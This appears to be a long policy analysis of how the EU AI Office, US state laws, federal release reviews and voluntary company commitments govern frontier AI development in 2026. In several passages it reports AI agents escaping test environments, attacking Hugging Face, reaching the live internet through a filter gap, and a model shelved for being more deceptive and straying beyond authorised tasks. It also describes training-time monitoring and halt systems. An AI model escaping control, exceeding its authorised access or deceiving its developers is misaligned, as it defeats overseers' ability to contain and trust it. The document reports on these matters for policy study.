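Press figures for the AI Office's staff often count different things. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in a written answer that the AI safety unit had more than 40 staff and the whole office more than 140, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures of 36 and more than 40 are probably for the same unit, counted at different times or with different rules for whom to include.

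| Number of staff | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 36 | The unit that evaluates the most advanced models, July 2026 |
| More than 40 | The AI safety unit, earlier in 2026 |
| More than 140 | The whole AI Office, earlier in 2026 |
| About 160 | The whole AI Office, if it had filled the 35 extra posts planned for the end of 2025 |
| At least 160 | Recommended staff for supervising general-purpose models alone, by 2030 |

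In autumn 2025 the whole AI Office had just over 125 staff and planned to hire 35 more, for a total of about 160. Virkkunen's figure of over 140 suggests that it later made some of those hires. The 2030 recommendation from Pour Demain, a think tank, is also 160, by coincidence, but it covers only the supervision of general-purpose models. If that work falls mainly to the safety unit, the unit would have to grow about fourfold.

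Even a staff of forty would leave the AI Office few people to follow one company's training from week to week. Forty people could provide five inspectors for each of eight frontier developers, but the office also has to read the answers of more than 30 companies, evaluate models for several kinds of catastrophic risk, and supervise some AI products, including those that a developer builds on its own model.

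Money alone would not quickly solve the AI Office's hiring problems. The office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, while technical staff at the leading companies could earn more than a million dollars. Its staff must be EU citizens, and hiring takes so long that some candidates accept other jobs. Transformer contrasts this with the UK's AI Security Institute, which had around 250 employees by August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. But the institute is not a regulator and has no AI law to enforce.

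The AI Office can get some of its expertise from outside. The Scientific Panel advises it, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, a post that had been vacant in 2025. The European Commission has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of agents. Outside experts can more easily help test models than read a developer's training code, because a company will be reluctant to show its trade secrets to people who may also work for its competitors.

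Before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now demand access under Article 92, but it still needs people who know what to look for.

### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission enforces directly against the largest companies. Its duties for very large platforms began in August 2023. That December the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, among others. It imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, in December 2025, about two years after opening the case.

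Christoph argues that the early proceedings mattered even without fines, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality saw the Commission ask for information and publish preliminary findings. Frontier developers may likewise keep better training records if they expect officials to ask for them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests only three weeks after it gained its powers, but it has since moved more slowly. Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had announced nothing comparable to the proceedings against X.

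The platform regulators had some advantages over the AI Office: more staff, years of experience with competition cases, and the power to threaten fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. But the AI Act gives the Commission alone the power to fine model developers. This avoids a weakness of the EU's data protection law, under which 27 national systems divide the work and some authorities have too few resources.

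If the first AI case took as long as the case against X, a developer that broke the rules in August 2026 might not pay a fine until late 2028, when it would probably have replaced the models concerned several times. A case can end much sooner if the company offers commitments that the Commission accepts. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok offered to withdraw the scheme from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding 105 days after opening the case. If an agreement with an AI developer took as long, the developer could get through two or three six-week rounds of post-training before it became binding. The agreement could apply to every later round, but the Commission would still need to know enough about the developer's training to judge whether the offer was adequate.

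## What can American governments enforce?

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so most legal duties come from three states. The federal government relies on executive orders and older powers over trade. The states can punish a developer that breaks its own published promises, but they have little power over how it trains a model. The federal government made one company withdraw two models at short notice, without publishing the standard it applied.

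### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

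The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company judges whether a model could be dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. None of the ten concerns rewards, graders or training data. The framework need only address catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

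SB 53 can still affect a training practice if the developer has made a promise about it. If a developer's framework said that it never scores the chain of thought, scoring it would break the law. But the developer can drop the promise, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the changed framework and its reasons. It could therefore remove the promise, start a six-week practice the same day and tell the public 30 days later, although leaving the old promise on its website in the meantime might count as a misleading statement.

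The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This second duty covers models that a company never sells, where the EU's AI Act is weakest. But a summary of risks need not explain how the company trained the model.

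SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The protection covers only staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs reinforcement learning might not qualify, even though they would know best what the grader received.

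The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the fine for breaking any of these publishing and reporting duties, or the company's own framework, at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A firm with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If a forbidden practice were worth $200 million to that firm, the fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught, unless a court counted hundreds of separate violations. The Act does not provide for inspections, so the Attorney General has to rely on ordinary investigative subpoenas.

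### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the legislature's bill with a near copy of SB 53, and that lawmakers bargained some stronger measures back in. The amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a developer now risks up to $1 million for its first violation and $3 million for each later one.

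The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's duties almost word for word, and likewise does not tell companies how to train their models. Its rules for reporting incidents are stricter. California gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours, which can start once they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. This could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand it until July. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only in July, while New York could ask whether the evidence in May was already sufficient.

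New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act, at the developers' expense. A large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and can owe $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The filing requirement resembles a licence to train, but the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts.

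The office's power to write regulations could affect training more. The office may consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and it might try to use this power to make developers report what they rewarded in each training run. That would probably be quicker than passing a new statute, but a developer would be likely to argue in court that such a rule went beyond the Act, which is mostly about managing catastrophic risk.

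Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely tracks those of California and New York. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether the developer complies with the Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* adds that the Act sets rules on the auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results.

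An auditor with good access might discover that a developer had scored the chain of thought, but this would be a breach only if the developer's framework had ruled it out. The first audits also won't begin until the start of 2028, almost 18 months after the governor's signature. In that time, a developer on a six-week cycle could revise its post-training about 13 times.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
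|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Rules on training methods | Only those in the company's own framework | Only those in the company's own framework | Only those in the company's own framework |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
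| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General, plus the new office for missing or false disclosure statements | Attorney General |
| Breaches | Two public allegations, no known fine | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

The information about the Illinois deadline and fines comes from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, in effect every major frontier developer in the world.

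From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of terms such as "frontier model", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The department can only recommend changes, so an outdated compute threshold would stay in force until legislators voted to amend it.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

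The first public allegation that a developer had violated California's AI safety law came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misbehaviour by high-risk models, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without these safeguards.

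OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that an earlier, weaker model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

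To win such a case, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court to interpret the company's own document against the company. This is a weakness of turning safety frameworks into law, because a violation is harder to prove when the developer's framework is vague. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September. It said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its newest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim may be easier to test, since anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

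Neither allegation concerned the most serious known event of the year, the July attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover that attack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain the gap. Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's models escaped during a test of hacking skills, so lawyers could disagree about whether either condition was met.

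OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did not need an amendment to act. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that he was building an AI accountability programme and that his office had already sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images. In September he announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of that month he followed it with a subpoena to OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

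California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its first page, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. The unfair competition law also forbids "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still be part of the case.

The lawsuit concerns the development of models more directly than SB 53 does. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards while experimenting with and training its models, that it tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that it missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop these practices. Such an order could also require the company to isolate and monitor its training and test environments. Neither general law names a technology, so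 changes in training methods have not made them obsolete.

The investigation also supports the view that officials struggle to find out what happens inside a developer. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. California also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI had said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring.

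The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 400,000 Californians about its safety practices, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion per defendant. The unfair competition law might therefore deter a large developer better than SB 53, although any penalty would come only after a case that could last for years.

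### Federal control over releases

The federal government has acted much faster than the states. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed officials to create a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most capable models before release. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

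Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Export controls normally restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew both models from the public altogether, perhaps because an online service can't easily separate foreign users from American ones. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

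OpenAI was more cautious with its next model. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a report from 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Officials presented the finished framework to leading developers at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Most of what is known comes from people familiar with the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites their description of a framework for closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either the abilities or the risk.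 Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified.

Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days of review, and officials reportedly want the review to happen as close to launch as possible. They would therefore examine the model after the developer had made most of its training choices. The developer may also have to limit its employees' access during the review. That would affect development more than the rest of the framework does, because staff often use an unreleased model in their research. For a developer that revised its post-training every six weeks, a 30-day review would take up most of a cycle.

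The federal intervention weakens the premise that binding rules take years, because an existing power over exports was enough to remove two models from the market at once. But the Commerce Department restricted the models' availability, not their training methods, so Anthropic could have continued to train the next version in the same way.

Officials who control a model's release can still influence how it is trained. A developer that expects them to worry about hacking might remove cyberattack material from its training data, or reward the model for refusing dangerous requests. But without published criteria, the developer doesn't know which changes would satisfy officials. In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company could face conflicting demands from Washington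 and the AI Office.

### Voluntary access or licensing?

The administration can first point to the order's statement that it creates no licensing requirement. The companies at the August meeting agreed to the framework, and in September six developers also signed the separate White House Accord. There is a reasonable argument for keeping some of the tests secret, since publishing them could show hostile states what American officials fear and help developers train models to pass. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that strongly criticizes the policy, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

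The think tank objects that these steps together created a licensing system, although no single step did. It argues that the restrictions on Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused a request. Congress never explicitly authorised such a system, and secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. A president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give early access to one political party and not the other.

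Opposition also comes from people who usually favour light regulation. Thierer, who earlier called soft law the "new normal", describes the arrangement as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objects that rules only technology companies have read cannot protect the public. Smaller developers worry that, because the framework appears to leave out openly released models, customers may prefer closed ones that seem to have government approval.

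The framework did work as a licence for GPT-5.6, as critics say. OpenAI limited the launch at the government's request and released the model generally only after officials agreed. It is less certain that the framework works as a licence for every developer, because no company is known to have refused a review and released its model anyway.

### Is a rule about a model's values a rule about speech?

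A law on training also has to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Training partly determines what a model will say, so a developer that rewards cautious medical advice or even-handed answers about abortion is choosing what kind of speech to offer the public. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as expression. If developers' training choices have similar protection, courts would apply their strictest review to a law that told developers to reward particular opinions, and would very probably strike it down.

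Some lawyers reply that a model's output is not anyone's speech, because no person chose the words. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody* about whether a company makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to an AI tool. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its chatbot's output was speech. But this reply is weakest for values that a developer has trained deliberately, because a company that writes a description of its model's character and rewards answers that match it has made many of the relevant choices itself.

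Many rules on training have nothing to do with opinions. A ban on scoring a model's chain of thought, for example, would apply whether the model was discussing tax policy or fixing code. Courts are more lenient towards a law that serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts speech no more than necessary. A duty to isolate models during hacking tests would raise even less of a speech problem. The problem would be much larger if a law required models to be "truthful" or "politically neutral", because officials would have to decide which answers qualified.

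The objection can also apply to disclosure rules. Courts often let governments require companies to state plain facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Requiring a developer to publish the values it rewards would look rather like that law, while requiring it to report a model's training computation, or a break-in by the model's agents, would look more like requiring a statement of fact.

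xAI has challenged another California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Its lawsuit called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A confidential report to a regulator would avoid much of the trade-secret problem, and the three state laws already keep some reports confidential or allow companies to redact what they publish.

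Informal pressure is harder to challenge than a statute. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, and points to a 2025 executive order against "woke AI". That order concerned models the government buys, and the government has more freedom as a customer. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten regulation to coerce others into suppressing speech the officials dislike. A developer could rely on that ruling, but it would have to sue the government while waiting for permission to release its next model.

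### Congress and the fight over state law

Opponents of state regulation have tried several times to override it. In May 2025 congressional leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate later rejected the ban 99 to 1. Another attempt, through that year's defence bill, drew opposition from a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general and also failed. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, from the California Attorney General's Office, describes these attempts and the office's opposition to a further one at the Federal Communications Commission.

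In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI regulation. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including those that might violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act only days later, as the National Law Review notes. Illinois passed its law the following summer.

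The main argument for overriding state law is that developers should not have to follow many different sets of rules. This has some merit for AI regulation in general but less for frontier models, because New York and Illinois largely copied California's rules. New York's office may also accept a suitable federal system of incident reporting in place of its own. A single federal law could still help by giving inspectors powers and resources that the states have not provided.

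Two bills introduced in 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give Congress a larger role. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, says that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" rather than within the national security apparatus. The Center for American Progress regards both bills as early attempts to deal with the risks. The Center wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, as long as the government discloses the restriction and the company can challenge it in court.

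## Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so its policy relies heavily on developers' public promises. The argument that regulators cannot keep up also relies heavily on these promises, as one way to spread good practice. Developers have signed four large joint agreements since 2023, and many also publish their own safety frameworks. Their record is mixed. OpenAI has kept at least one expensive promise, while Anthropic has withdrawn one of its most demanding promises.

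### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to sign eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using evidence up to the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and searched each company's publications for proof.

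The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent (four indicators). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17 per cent in this area, and 11 companies scored zero.

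These figures can understate compliance because Wang and colleagues counted anything a company didn't document as not done. A company that kept all 30 parts of its promises but documented only 16 would score 53 per cent, the same as a company that kept only those 16. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The low score for security is weak evidence of poor security, because a company may have good security reasons for not describing how it protects its model weights, and some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

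The scores could also be too generous. They rely on what companies wrote about themselves, and they don't show whether a company changed anything because of its promise. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models for dangerous abilities even if it hadn't signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done to fulfil a commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

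Some of the commitments were hard to break because they were vague. Companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, for example, without saying what that involved. The July 2023 version also covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time. Read literally, it would have let a company slightly behind the leaders release a new model without any of the promised testing. The September version closed much of this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best model instead.

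None of the eight commitments covered rewards, graders or the choice of training data, so a company could have earned a perfect score whatever it did in those three areas.

### The Seoul commitments

The next large agreement dealt more directly with training. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define a level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

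Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework. In an update before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) pointed to the Preparedness Framework it had published in December 2023. xAI had only a draft ready for the summit, and took about six months to publish the new version it had promised within three. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. The Seoul commitments therefore produced documents, though some were late.

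It is much harder to check whether a company would stop developing a dangerous model, because each company sets its own limit and runs most of the tests itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development and provisions for updating the framework among the features that companies' frameworks share. A company can therefore promise to stop and later withdraw that promise.

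### Keeping a promise by rewriting it

A developer can comply with its framework by deleting a promise before acting against it. An auditor who compared its conduct each month with the version then in force would find no violations, even though the original promise had protected nobody when it was needed.

Companies' own safety frameworks are usually more precise than joint commitments but much easier to change. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed theirs in important ways. A single company can't rewrite a joint commitment in this way, but companies that negotiate a text together tend to agree on vague wording.

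In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026. The company explained that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe". The same revision also added regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

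The explanation is somewhat persuasive, because a pause by one careful company could let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set limit. Because each company sets its own limit, Anthropic could drop the pledge to pause and still say it was keeping the Seoul promise.

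OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, the original rated four kinds of risk, including persuasion, from low to critical. The 2025 version no longer covered persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

The new version also said OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its requirements quietly, but the clause still lets its standard depend on what its least careful competitor does. If several companies adopted similar clauses, a single high-risk release without adequate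 safeguards could lead all of them to lower their standards.

OpenAI also changed its rule for the most dangerous models. The 2023 version of its *Preparedness Framework* ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained "Critical" after safeguards. The 2025 version requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks of a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The later wording is more flexible, but OpenAI would still have to slow down or stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

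A company that revises a commitment isn't necessarily weakening it. Marchant and other supporters of soft law value it because companies can change it quickly, and OpenAI made some of its changes in response to new training methods. In 2025 it expanded its automated tests because it was updating models more often without a major new training run. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring developers to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning.

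No outsider can veto a change that weakens a company's framework, and state laws that make frameworks enforceable still let companies revise them. Since May 2026, OpenAI has also put its legal duties in a document separate from its Preparedness Framework, so California may be unable to enforce some of the framework's promises.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four parts:

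- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the other three groups and make sure that the company acts on them.

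Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Accord explicitly covers training. It requires developers to monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training but lets them choose the rewards. A developer that scored the chain of thought would comply as long as its own controls allowed such scoring.

The Accord has no penalty for a breach. Duball reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as "a start". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

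A company that broke the Accord might still face consequences. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the task force that oversees it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so a developer that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would risk a lawsuit. In October, the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). However, punishment is much less certain under a warning from officials than under a statute that sets a penalty.

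The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on some:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process and timetable for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
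| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance, which is only an aim |

The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, but they mostly cover setting up the system. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House says the controls should monitor a model's alignment around "critical areas" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). But IT之家's Chinese report on the meeting, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), notes that nobody has fully defined those areas. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December and have no minimum standards for it to audit until a month later.

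Even so, the Accord's first deadlines fall only about three months after the signing. If all six companies meet them, each will have an outside auditor a year before Illinois law requires one. How much the public benefits will depend on the quality of the auditors and on what the companies let them see.

### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

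| Agreement | Companies | Main promises | Deadlines | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16, including Apple from 2024 | Test models, protect weights, report on capabilities and risks | None | No designated body |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 at first | Publish a safety framework and stop if risks are intolerable | Frameworks by February 2025 | No designated body |
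| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | December 2026 and January 2027 | Auditors that the companies hire |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 10 | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared incident alerts | None | Outside testers, where appropriate |

The Paris Call is weaker than the Accord on outside checks, because the phrase "where appropriate" lets a signatory decide that testing isn't appropriate. Its promise to share alerts could be more valuable. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so a prompt alert can help other developers find a problem without any threat of punishment. But two of the largest developers are outside the arrangement, and one of them, Meta, has reported its own incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

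### Restraint that costs money

Hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer far less than delaying a model, so OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 are a better test of whether companies restrain themselves when doing so hurts their business.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It slowed work on the model and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had promised to do this in its Preparedness Framework, before it knew which model would require it. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety reasons.

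OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". When OpenAI published it on 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold. OpenAI had also begun using AI systems to monitor its models during training and testing, which it estimated added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computation being monitored. The company will not pass that cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

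The delay to Astra itself seems to have been short, since customers began receiving the model about a month after OpenAI first warned about it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Fortune (2026) reported a week later that the company had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI paused again later that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that, in its safety case, it had assumed the model could not reach the internet.

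OpenAI had resumed frontier training with stronger defences by 23 October, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Two pauses within three months are a substantial interruption for a company with close competitors, though neither stopped all of its work.

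OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. No American law required OpenAI to hold back a model for failing such a test. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

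These decisions are good evidence that developers sometimes sacrifice something to follow a voluntary rule, but weaker evidence of how developers behave in general. In August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

### The pressure behind the pauses

OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure throughout this period. In June the Commerce Department had shown, in Anthropic's case, that it could force a developer to take models off the market. The Hugging Face attack became public in July, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but also said the attack had underlined their urgency.

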